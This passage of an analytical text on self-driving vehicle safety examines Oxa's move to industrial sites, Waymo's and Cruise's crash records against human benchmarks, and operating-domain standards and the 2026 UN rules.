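Paul Newman and Ingmar Posner founded the company as Oxbotica in 2014. Colin McManus, an engineer who has been there since the beginning, told Lofthouse that Newman's pitch was to avoid robotaxis and build software that could drive many kinds of vehicle. McManus worried a little at the time that such a general design would make the company fall behind.

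The company called its goal "universal autonomy". *Significant scale-up investment for Oxford spinout*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, uses the term for safe and sustainable self-driving by vehicles of every kind and size, anywhere. This would be the widest possible ODD, and nobody could validate it. The company's actual plans were more specific but varied. Highways News' *Oxbotica appoints former Microsoft and AWS exec as CEO* mentions passenger shuttles in major cities with the German parts maker ZF, and vehicles for the oil company bp at wind farms, solar farms and refineries. Other partners wanted grocery deliveries and mining trucks.

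By 2024 Newman was arguing for much narrower claims. In IMI's *What's it like behind the wheel of an AV?*, he says it is smarter to assure a particular vehicle for a particular route than to claim it can drive everywhere. A company would get there by adding one place at a time.

Newman's reasons are partly financial. According to finanzen.at, he told Bloomberg that self-driving passenger cars require investment in the tens of billions, new supply chains and a bet on uncertain regulation. Stan Boland had given similar reasons for FiveAI's retreat from robotaxis. Newman also argues that industrial sites are technically easier. In Tech.eu's *UK self-driving startup Oxa raises $103M to scale industrial deployments*, he says that on such sites it is "extremely clear" what a company must do to make a product.

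Accounts differ on when the change happened. Lofthouse's 2023 article presents industrial work as part of the original vision. According to *شركة «أوكسا» البريطانية*, a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, Newman said in October 2026 that Oxa had spent 11 years on road vehicles before widening its focus to industry. Both can be true, because the company had industrial partners early on while its best-known trials took place on roads. Oxa hasn't given up passenger transport entirely, and Oxford University Innovation lists a shuttle project in Sunderland among the company's recent work.

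### Two claims to be first, and an empty vehicle in Oxford

According to Oxford University Innovation, Oxa was the first company to test self-driving vehicles on the UK's public roads, in 2016. The university's RobotCar has an older claim, from 2013. The two claims are compatible because RobotCar belonged to a research group, and Oxbotica did not yet exist. However, finanzen.at calls the company the first to test self-driving cars on British roads, which contradicts the 2013 claim. None of these claims is evidence of safety.

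In May 2022 the company claimed another first, a journey in Oxford with nobody on board. Sowery (2022), in *Zero-occupancy autonomous vehicle journey on-road completed by Oxbotica*, reports that the company called it Europe's first such journey on "publicly accessible roads", a phrase that can include roads off the public highway, such as one through a business park. The vehicle was an electric prototype from Applied EV, running Oxbotica's software. Sowery doesn't name the road or give the vehicle's speed or the length of the journey.

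The "zero-occupancy" vehicle also had to be supervised. Highways, a trade magazine, pointed out that the code of practice required a driver or operator, "in or out of the vehicle", who was ready to resume control. The company said it had followed the code, so somebody outside the vehicle must have been watching it. Neither report says who that was, or whether they were at the roadside, in a following car or in a control room.

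The journey tested more than DRIVEN had because nobody on board could take the wheel, but the safety argument still relied on a human operator. The evidence would be stronger if the company had said how many journeys the vehicle made and how often the operator stepped in.

The insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe accepted the risk by taking part in a policy designed for Level 4 driving on open roads. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so its agreement is some evidence of safety, although a company from the same Japanese group later invested in Oxbotica.

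The next planned step was a service delivering orders for the online grocer Ocado from 2023. Ocado told Highways that shoppers would at first have to collect their groceries from the vehicle at the kerb or in the driveway. By March 2026 Ocado had written down the value of its stake in Oxa. finanzen.at reports that Ocado and another shareholder, IP Group, cited funding delays and changed business prospects as their reasons.

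### Automating a port tractor

To automate the tractors that haul containers from a port's quay cranes to its storage yard, Oxa would first need to fit them with new hardware. *DP World to trial autonomous logistics at Dubai's Jebel Ali Port* (Musa, 2026) describes Oxa Ware, a set of modular parts that bolt on to existing vehicles. Oxa says it can convert a heavy-duty port truck in under a day, according to Tech.eu. Fitting the parts is only a small part of the work, because the converted truck must still be shown to be safe on the site.

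Oxa Driver, the self-driving software, then combines data from radar, cameras and lidar and drives the tractor. A cloud service, Oxa Hub, manages the fleet. Another program, YellowBird, checks that Oxa Driver's driving stays "careful and competent", the standard in the Automated Vehicles Act. IMI's article illustrates this kind of check with the Highway Code's advice to leave 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist. A vehicle may have to pass closer than that, and the operator must then have data to explain why.

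Newman calls YellowBird independent, though Oxa makes both YellowBird and Oxa Driver, the software it monitors. Where YellowBird gets its information matters more than who makes it. If it relies on Oxa Driver's own detections, it will also miss any pedestrian the driving software misses, and will record a safe pass. A monitor with its own perception could catch that error.

Before the tractor can work, Oxa has to prepare the software for that particular port. Oxford University Innovation calls this "hyperlocal" training and assurance, and says Oxa does it with simulation, generative AI and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a site. Oxa's public descriptions omit many details, such as how engineers survey a site and who signs it off, but they suggest that engineers define the route and operating conditions, build the virtual copy, test the software in it, and then move to a closed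 course and finally the real site. Monitoring continues after launch, and any problems lead to new requirements and new simulated tests.

The most detailed account of the simulated tests comes from Camilla Fowler, then the company's head of safety assurance, whom James (2023), in *Oxbotica’s guide to the safe commercial deployment of automated vehicles*, interviewed. She described MetaDriver, a tool that starts with a small set of real scenarios and generates thousands of variations by changing the weather, visibility, road layout, street furniture and other road users. The tests address three questions:

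- Do I see it right?
- Am I doing it right?
- Can I trust myself right now?

The last is close to introspection, which Newman and Posner's research group had studied a decade earlier.

Varying five conditions, with ten settings each, produces 100,000 versions of one scenario. But changing a condition such as the weather will not add a mobile crane reversing out from between two stacks of containers if the original scenarios don't include one.

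Fowler said that MetaDriver finds unusual cases 1,000 times faster on average than traditional testing. This is a company figure, and the interview doesn't explain what counts as an unusual case or which traditional method was used for comparison. Even if the figure is right, it measures the speed of falsification, the search for failures, and a port operator would also want to know how often the remaining failures will occur.

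In March 2025, Oxa planned to use Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of generative world models, in this work, according to Computer Weekly's *Oxa and Applied EV drive for first in industrial mobility automation*.

### What the British Standards Institution assessed

*Safety is our business* claims that Oxa is the "first and only" autonomy company in the world to have a global certification body recognise its safety case. The assessment behind this claim was fairly thorough. Oxbotica says it took six months and had two stages. Auditors from the British Standards Institution (BSI) reviewed documents, visited the company and watched a live Project Endeavour trial in Birmingham.

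The assessment was narrower than the claim suggests. BSI compared the safety case with the code of practice, PAS 1881 and PAS 1883. PAS 1881 is the specification for safety cases for trials and development testing on UK roads, and PAS 1883 is the specification for ODDs. The assessment is therefore evidence that Oxbotica managed its trials properly, but not that a driverless tractor is safe in commercial service at a port. The trial it examined also took place several years and many software versions ago.

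The people involved also had close ties. BSI's *Driving standards for autonomous vehicles with Project Endeavour* describes BSI as a partner in the project whose safety case it assessed. TRL, which observed the audit as an independent expert, was another partner and had written PAS 1881. Fowler, the specification's technical author, later joined Oxbotica. These ties made the audit less independent than an outsider might assume. They needn't mean it was lenient, since the few people who understand a young field will keep dealing with one another.

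Oxa's safety page also lists ISO 27001 and TISAX certificates. Both cover information security, which matters for a fleet connected to the cloud, but neither covers how a vehicle drives.

### Losses, investors and a port in Dubai

Oxbotica announced a $140 million Series C round in January 2023. In March 2026 Oxa announced another $103 million, the first part of a Series D round. The British government's National Wealth Fund invested $50 million of that, according to its *Oxa Raises $103m in Series D First Close* (2026). The other investors included the venture arms of Nvidia and bp.

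City AM's *Autonomous vehicle firm Oxa taps BP, Nvidia in $103m funding round* also reported that, in its latest accounts, Oxa had lost £68.9 million on turnover of £3.1 million, or about £22 for every £1 of sales. The loss had grown by more than 90% in a year, which Oxa attributed to software development and a large charge for its employee share plan. That charge may not have been a cash cost, so the company was probably spending less than the loss implies. If it did lose cash at that rate, the $103 million would last about 13 months.

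The gap shows how far Oxa is from operating at scale. Newman said in October that economic models from some markets show savings of more than $160,000 per vehicle per year. If that is right and customers pay Oxa half of the savings, Oxa would need about 1,150 vehicles in service to cover a loss of £68.9 million, before counting the cost of supplying and maintaining them. Its 2025 partnership with Applied EV was to begin with 100 vehicles.

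Oxa's largest publicly known prospect is in Dubai. In August 2026 Oxa and the Dubai Future Foundation launched a joint venture, SHIFFT, to automate vehicles at ports and airports. WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation, Oxa launch Autonomous Logistics Future Lab* (2026) gives a target of the end of 2027 for the venture's first commercial deployment, 13 years after Oxbotica's founding. The report describes Newman as chief executive, a post Gavin Jackson still held in March.

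On 6 November the port operator DP World became SHIFFT's first strategic partner. DP World has more than 900 vehicles at Jebel Ali, so success there could by itself bring Oxa close to the scale it needs. The commitment is small so far. PortNews' *DP World becomes first partner in autonomous vehicle plan* says the partners have not disclosed the investment, the number of vehicles or a timetable for Jebel Ali. Oxa says two converted terminal tractors are on their way to Dubai, but has not said that DP World will use them. The National Wealth Fund had expected Oxa to complete its funding round in the first half of 2026, but Musa's report in November still mentions only the first close.

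Oxa has industrial customers elsewhere, including the logistics firms DHL (at Heathrow) and Vantec. None of these announcements gives the number of vehicles that run there without a person on board, so it's hard to tell trials from routine service.

### What a closed site makes easier to prove

Low speed helps most. With the braking and reaction time used earlier, a vehicle at 15 mph stops in about 7 metres, just short of the child who runs out 8 metres ahead. But a loaded tractor may brake more slowly than a car. At half the braking rate, it would need about 11 metres and hit the child, so the site would need a lower speed limit near places where people walk.

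Driving the same route many times a day also builds evidence faster. In the Oxford work on performance records, a demanding standard required nearly 690 correct detections in a row at a single place. RobotCar passed each point on its route about twice a week, so it would have needed more than six years even with a person to detect on every pass. A tractor that makes 40 trips a day could reach that number in under three weeks. The trips would not be fully independent, since many would happen in the same weather, but they would include each day's low sun and each night's floodlights.

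The owner of a closed site can also change the site, for example by training workers to keep to marked paths or banning parking at a blind corner. Just British's *One million vehicles moved without drivers* (2026) reports that BMW moved more than 53,000 newly built cars without drivers in a year at its MINI plant in Oxford. According to 24tv.ua's *Машини їздять самі ще до виїзду з заводу*, the cameras and lidar scanners are in the plant, not on the cars. A sensor on the far wall can detect a person behind a van who is hidden from every sensor on the approaching car. Oxa puts its sensors on the vehicles, which suits large sites and avoids installing equipment everywhere, but does not remove the blind spots.

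PortNews reports that the automated vehicles at Jebel Ali will work in the same areas as manually driven ones. Oxa will therefore need to predict how human drivers behave, and simulated road users trained on data from public roads may not behave like drivers in a container yard.

Evidence from one site also doesn't transfer easily to the next. Under hyperlocal assurance, a good record at Heathrow is weak evidence that a vehicle can handle glare, dust or crane traffic in Dubai. On a strict reading, Oxa has to gather part of its evidence again at each new site, much as it does for each new software version, and it plans to expand to many places one by one.

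The mileage is small as well. Twenty tractors each driving 50 miles a day would cover 365,000 miles in a year. If they had no collisions, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of about 8 collisions per million miles at 95% confidence. That is more than four times the rate of reported crashes on American roads. The right benchmark for a port, though, would be the collision rate of its own drivers in the same yard rather than the rate on public roads, and that record usually belongs to the port.

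Public oversight is weaker too. Lofthouse notes that workplace health and safety rules are more likely to apply on such sites than road law, and The Next Web's *Oxa secures $103M Series D first close to scale autonomous vehicles* (2026) presents the lighter regulation as a commercial advantage. With lighter regulation, much of the judgement about whether a vehicle is safe enough falls to Oxa, site operators and their insurers.

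Oxa says it has a "consistently strong safety record". Its safety page gives no mileage, hours of operation, collisions or takeovers, so outsiders can't check the claim. The company should have most of these figures, because it says its monitoring identifies infractions and incidents. Newman told IMI that YellowBird's output contains no intellectual property and that Oxa would "happily share data" to show how an event unfolded. Oxa has also pressed the British government and the UN body that sets vehicle rules to make companies share more data. It could start by publishing the hours of operation, takeovers and collisions at each of its own industrial sites.

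## Crash records of driverless fleets

Oxa can keep the collision figures from its industrial sites private, but companies that run driverless cars on American public roads must report their crashes to the federal government. Waymo also publishes its mileage. These crash reports and mileage figures are the largest body of direct evidence on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel, according to its safety page.

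### The federal reporting order

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report a crash if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, but the reports also let outsiders check a company's safety claims.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied the crash reports that companies must file under an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They did the work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and their preprint describes the order's weaknesses. At first companies had to report any physical contact, so the files include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA moved the threshold closer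 to the one for police reports. The order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. One crash can also appear several times, since General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed reports on Cruise's cars. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.

Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. As a result, selecting "none" in the records for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined (Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*).

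### Waymo's figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison. It is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent than the human benchmark, those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% less frequent, and those at intersections were 96% less frequent. The safety page applies the same methods to nearly five times the mileage, with similar results. The table gives its main types of injury crash.

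| Injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

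Across all crash types, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected from the benchmark. The 95% interval for this reduction is about 79% to 85%, accounting only for chance in Waymo's count. Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, but the interval is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because there were only about three such crashes against an expected 58.

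### From 64 crashes to a rate ratio

Teoh and colleagues' comparison is easier to follow, and Waymo did not make it. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures exclude freeways.

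Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower.

The usual interval for such a ratio comes from its logarithm, whose standard error is

√(1/64 + 1/900,509) ≈ 0.125.

Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives 0.245, and e^0.245 is about 1.28. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.28 gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the published one. There are so many human crashes that they add almost nothing to the uncertainty. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but it had only two such crashes there, too few to show whether the rates really differ.

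### Which crashes to count

The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of which crashes to count affects the result far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in the period. Counting all of them would make Waymo's rate 83% higher than the human rate, but human drivers seldom report minor damage to the police. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counting only the 25 crashes that Teoh and colleagues were confident about would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. They also counted the 39 doubtful ones to be conservative.

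Waymo's page avoids most of this problem by counting only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. Human drivers still leave some injury crashes unreported, so Waymo assumes, from a federal estimate, that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 American traffic had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the second figure. The RAND benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so comparing a fleet with it makes human drivers look safer than they are.

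### Matching the roads and the drivers

Crash rates vary widely between places. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Within each city, Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts usually have higher rates.

This weighting could explain much of the disagreement over San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 even without the correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix the two methods give almost the same rate, about 1.3. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues' rates, for an earlier period, imply 76% fewer. Weighting by district is fairer in principle because it compares drivers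 on similar streets, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat it.

Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, the comparisons make them look worse than they are. Waymo's cars are also newer, which makes them look better, but this effect seems small. A study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models.

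Waymo says it can't build a separate benchmark for attentive drivers, like those in its NIEON model, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. A smaller share of serious crashes injure someone when the car is automated, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside. The airbag point is a good answer, since crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% rarer than the benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

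### Who caused the crash

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and outside reviews suggest that other drivers cause most of them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

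Such reviews depend on descriptions that the companies write. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions and compared the results with the recorded points of contact. The contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Leaving fault out of the main comparison is therefore sensible.

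Waymo's crash count can also leave out crashes that its cars helped to cause. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later an SUV pulled round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This treats both sets of crashes the same way, but it omits a kind of harm that a very cautious car may be especially likely to cause.

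The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so the 271 million miles are no evidence about how safe its freeway driving was. Waymo's cars could use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026, when the company stopped all freeway driving in the United States after a ban in California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

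### Deaths

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare death rates yet. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the software never changes.

In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in the cities studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. As a rough comparison, Waymo's cars would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in their first 50 million miles at that rate. They had none, but that would happen about a third of the time even if their fatal crash rate were the same as human drivers'.

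At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, Waymo would need to have had at most one. It would have about a 66% chance of passing that test if its true rate were 80% lower than the human rate, and about a 20% chance if its rate were half the human rate. Waymo's page includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse, which contains about three crashes, so by its definitions at most about three were fatal. This mileage gives a fair chance of detecting a large improvement, but detecting a modest one would take many more miles.

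All these totals combine many versions of the software. More than four-fifths of the miles were driven after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group, and that it judges new releases by other methods before deploying them.

### Red lights, school buses and floods

These figures don't count cases where a car runs a red light without hitting anything. In June 2026 CNN published an investigation based on government records and social media videos. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a Spanish-language summary, it documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars made serious errors such as running red lights, entering oncoming lanes, driving into active crime scenes and brushing past pedestrians who were crossing legally. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New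 Ones*, also mentions disruption to emergency services.

CNN's findings on crashes were closer to Waymo's own. It analysed about 1,200 crash reports from January 2025 to April 2026. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in most of the crashes, and none of those where it appeared to be at fault led to an injury classed as serious. Waymo replied that its technology already makes roads safer and that the whole fleet learns from each incident.

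Videos of driverless cars running red lights don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many red lights the cars obeyed. People run red lights too, so the videos also don't show that the cars are worse than human drivers. The videos are more useful for finding faults. After a Waymo ran a red light in Dallas, the company told FOX 4 that the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*). Engineers can test for this specific perception failure elsewhere.

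NHTSA can investigate such faults, and companies recall vehicles to correct them, often with a software update. Waymo's recalls include these:

- In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 cars because they had driven past stopped school buses.
- In 2026 it filed a recall after an empty car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio.
- In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction zones, according to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

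A fleet's average crash rate is weak evidence about any particular fault, as the school bus recall shows. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, bus cameras in Austin caught Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses at least 22 times in one school year, with children visible in seven of the videos. The latest case came eight days after NHTSA announced the recall. Waymo responded that its cars have 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers and that their behaviour around buses had materially improved since the software update.

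The pedestrian figure may well be right, but it covers every street and hour, and children crossing in front of a bus account for a tiny part of it. A car could have an excellent record with pedestrians overall and still be dangerous at bus stops. To judge the fault itself, an outsider would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass stopped buses.

Federal investigators are also examining a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

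Philip Koopman, whose 2019 paper on certification FiveAI published, argues that besides having a good average safety record, a car should not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers' doesn't by itself make a service safe.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, has warned that automated cars may brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. So far Waymo's record doesn't support this concern. In Teoh and colleagues' data, its cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Still, Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes.

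### Cruise

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo but had a much higher crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 15.5 crashes per million miles in the city for human Uber drivers, 14.1 for Waymo, 58.6 for Cruise's pilot, and 63.9 for Cruise's later commercial service. These rates include minor crashes, and Cruise's are based on only about 44 crashes in 727,000 miles, but a fourfold difference from Waymo is still too large to be due to chance.

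In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped all driverless operations that month, and General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business.

Cruise's service ended because of the harm its car caused after a crash, when it moved off with a person underneath. A tally of who started each crash would attribute this one to the human driver. Human drivers' crashes rarely happen this way, so neither a benchmark based on them nor a list of ordinary scenarios would have drawn much attention to the danger.

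### What simulation had predicted

Waymo's later crash record is close to some of its earlier predictions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which combined real and simulated contacts, reported no collisions with fixed objects and no cases of a car leaving the road. Waymo has since had two single-vehicle injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts 72, and no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, where it predicts 54.

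Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of one of the drivers. Its car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Reductions on the road were smaller but followed the same pattern. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The comparison is loose, since the reconstructed crashes were all fatal and the crashes in the road data were mostly minor.

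Reconstructions of human crashes can test only situations that human drivers got into. They would not include an empty car stopped in a freeway lane, or one that drives into a flooded road because nobody is on board to intervene.

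## The safety case: joining the evidence within a stated operating domain

Waymo's crash record became informative only after its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. The company had to approve the first of those miles without that record, and it still has to approve every new software release before that release has its own record. The evidence available for these decisions comes in forms that can't be added together, such as a predicted collision rate, a detector's error rate and a proof about one of the planner's rules.

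Developers combine such evidence in a safety case. They break one claim about the whole vehicle into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. The overall claim applies only inside the operational design domain (ODD), so engineers first have to define the ODD precisely enough for a vehicle to detect that it is leaving.

### Writing down the operating domain

Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick was the technical author of the British specification for this, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), better known as PAS 1883. FiveAI, Wayve, TRL and Oxfordshire County Council sat on its steering group. It sorts an ODD into three parts:

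- Scenery is everything that doesn't move, including the type of road, its surface, junctions, bridges and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions are weather, fog, dust and light, plus any radio or satellite signals the vehicle depends on.
- Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

One example in PAS 1883 comes from the Capri project, an off-road trial in the same London park where DRIVEN held its finale. Capri's ODD allowed shared paths, wet ground, wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 mm an hour, but excluded ice, floods and potholes. The only other traffic it allowed was vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised vehicles, so a maintenance van on the path would have put the vehicle outside its ODD.

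A developer who lists only a broad heading accepts everything under it. An ODD that allows "rain" with no limit includes a cloudburst, which PAS 1883 defines as more than 100 mm an hour. Checklists also miss conditions that depend on one another. The checklist in another of the examples allows motorways, and only the written version excludes them in rain.

Even a numerical limit on rainfall is ambiguous unless it specifies how the rain is measured. Suppose the limit is 10 mm an hour and the gauge averages over one minute. If rain falls at 30 mm an hour for 20 seconds and then stops, the gauge reads 10 mm an hour, although the vehicle has just driven through rain at three times its limit. PAS 1883 therefore requires developers to state the time and area over which they measure rain.

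The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) built on this work in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, published in 2023. ISO 34503 also sets requirements for the format of an ODD, which PAS 1883 had left open. BSI withdrew the original PAS 1883 in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025*, which gives guidance on applying ISO 34503.

### Leaving the domain

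Under PAS 1883, an automated driving system has to monitor both itself and the conditions around it. Some limits are easy to anticipate, such as sunset or the edge of the permitted area, while others, such as a patch of fog, arrive with little warning. The vehicle can measure some conditions itself and receive reports of others from a weather station or a dispatcher. Ice is harder to detect, since a vehicle may get no sign of it until the wheels slip. Introspection can help here, because a perception system's growing uncertainty is a warning whatever the cause.

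A vehicle near its limits can slow down or, at Level 3, ask the person to take over. If neither is enough, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue.

Stopping can be dangerous, as the crash beside the stationary Waymo on US 101 showed. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different failures. A car with one failed camera might drive slowly to a depot, while a car that has lost all its sensors can only brake.

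The United Nations rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate, since a stopped car still poses some risk. Regulators are still working out what should happen after a car reaches this condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, British officials submitted a paper on the question in September. The paper leaves open when the automation should switch off and what the company must record and report.

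### What the standards require

Several standards cover different ways an automated vehicle can hurt someone. If a car hits a pedestrian because a lidar cable broke, the failure falls under ISO 26262. If every part worked as designed but the detector mistook her for a signpost, the failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers what is often called the "safety of the intended functionality".

| Document | Scope | Main requirement |
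|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, then design and test the parts accordingly |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as glare or a misread sign | Find the conditions that trigger them, and reduce the number still unknown |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products as a whole | Write a safety case for a stated use and environment |
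| PAS 1881 | British trials and development testing | Write a safety case for the trial |

In ISO 26262, controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. In an ordinary car, it is mostly the driver who must react. When a driverless car fails, only other road users can react, so its makers can claim much less credit for controllability.

ISO 21448 defines two terms that a safety case needs. An acceptance criterion states an acceptable level of risk, such as "fewer injuries per mile than human drivers." A validation target is the measured value that shows the system meets that criterion, which could be "no missed pedestrian in 3,000 test encounters." Neither ISO 21448 nor the other documents set a single crash rate that every vehicle must achieve.

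The newer *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, published by BSI, gives guidance for Level 3 and 4 vehicles from design to monitoring after launch. It exempts any system that was already in development when it was published.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", submit to audits of their safety management and monitor performance continuously.

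The forum issued the same rules under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved in each other's countries without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The 1958 version of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, isn't yet in force. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. There are 62 parties, so blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

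According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also describes the choice of a structured argument over a single performance figure. A structured argument suits systems that differ greatly in design and ODD, but it gives the official who reads it considerable discretion.

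Some of the assessment rules still need work. British officials reported in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan has proposed a separate review of end-to-end systems like Wayve's, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of a failure in a single learned model. A June amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the limits of their simulation tools, which is a sensible response to problems like the overcautious simulated drivers described earlier.

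China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. In the United States, NHTSA is updating guidance that will remain voluntary, and has proposed a chapter on safety cases. NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027.

### Waymo's method

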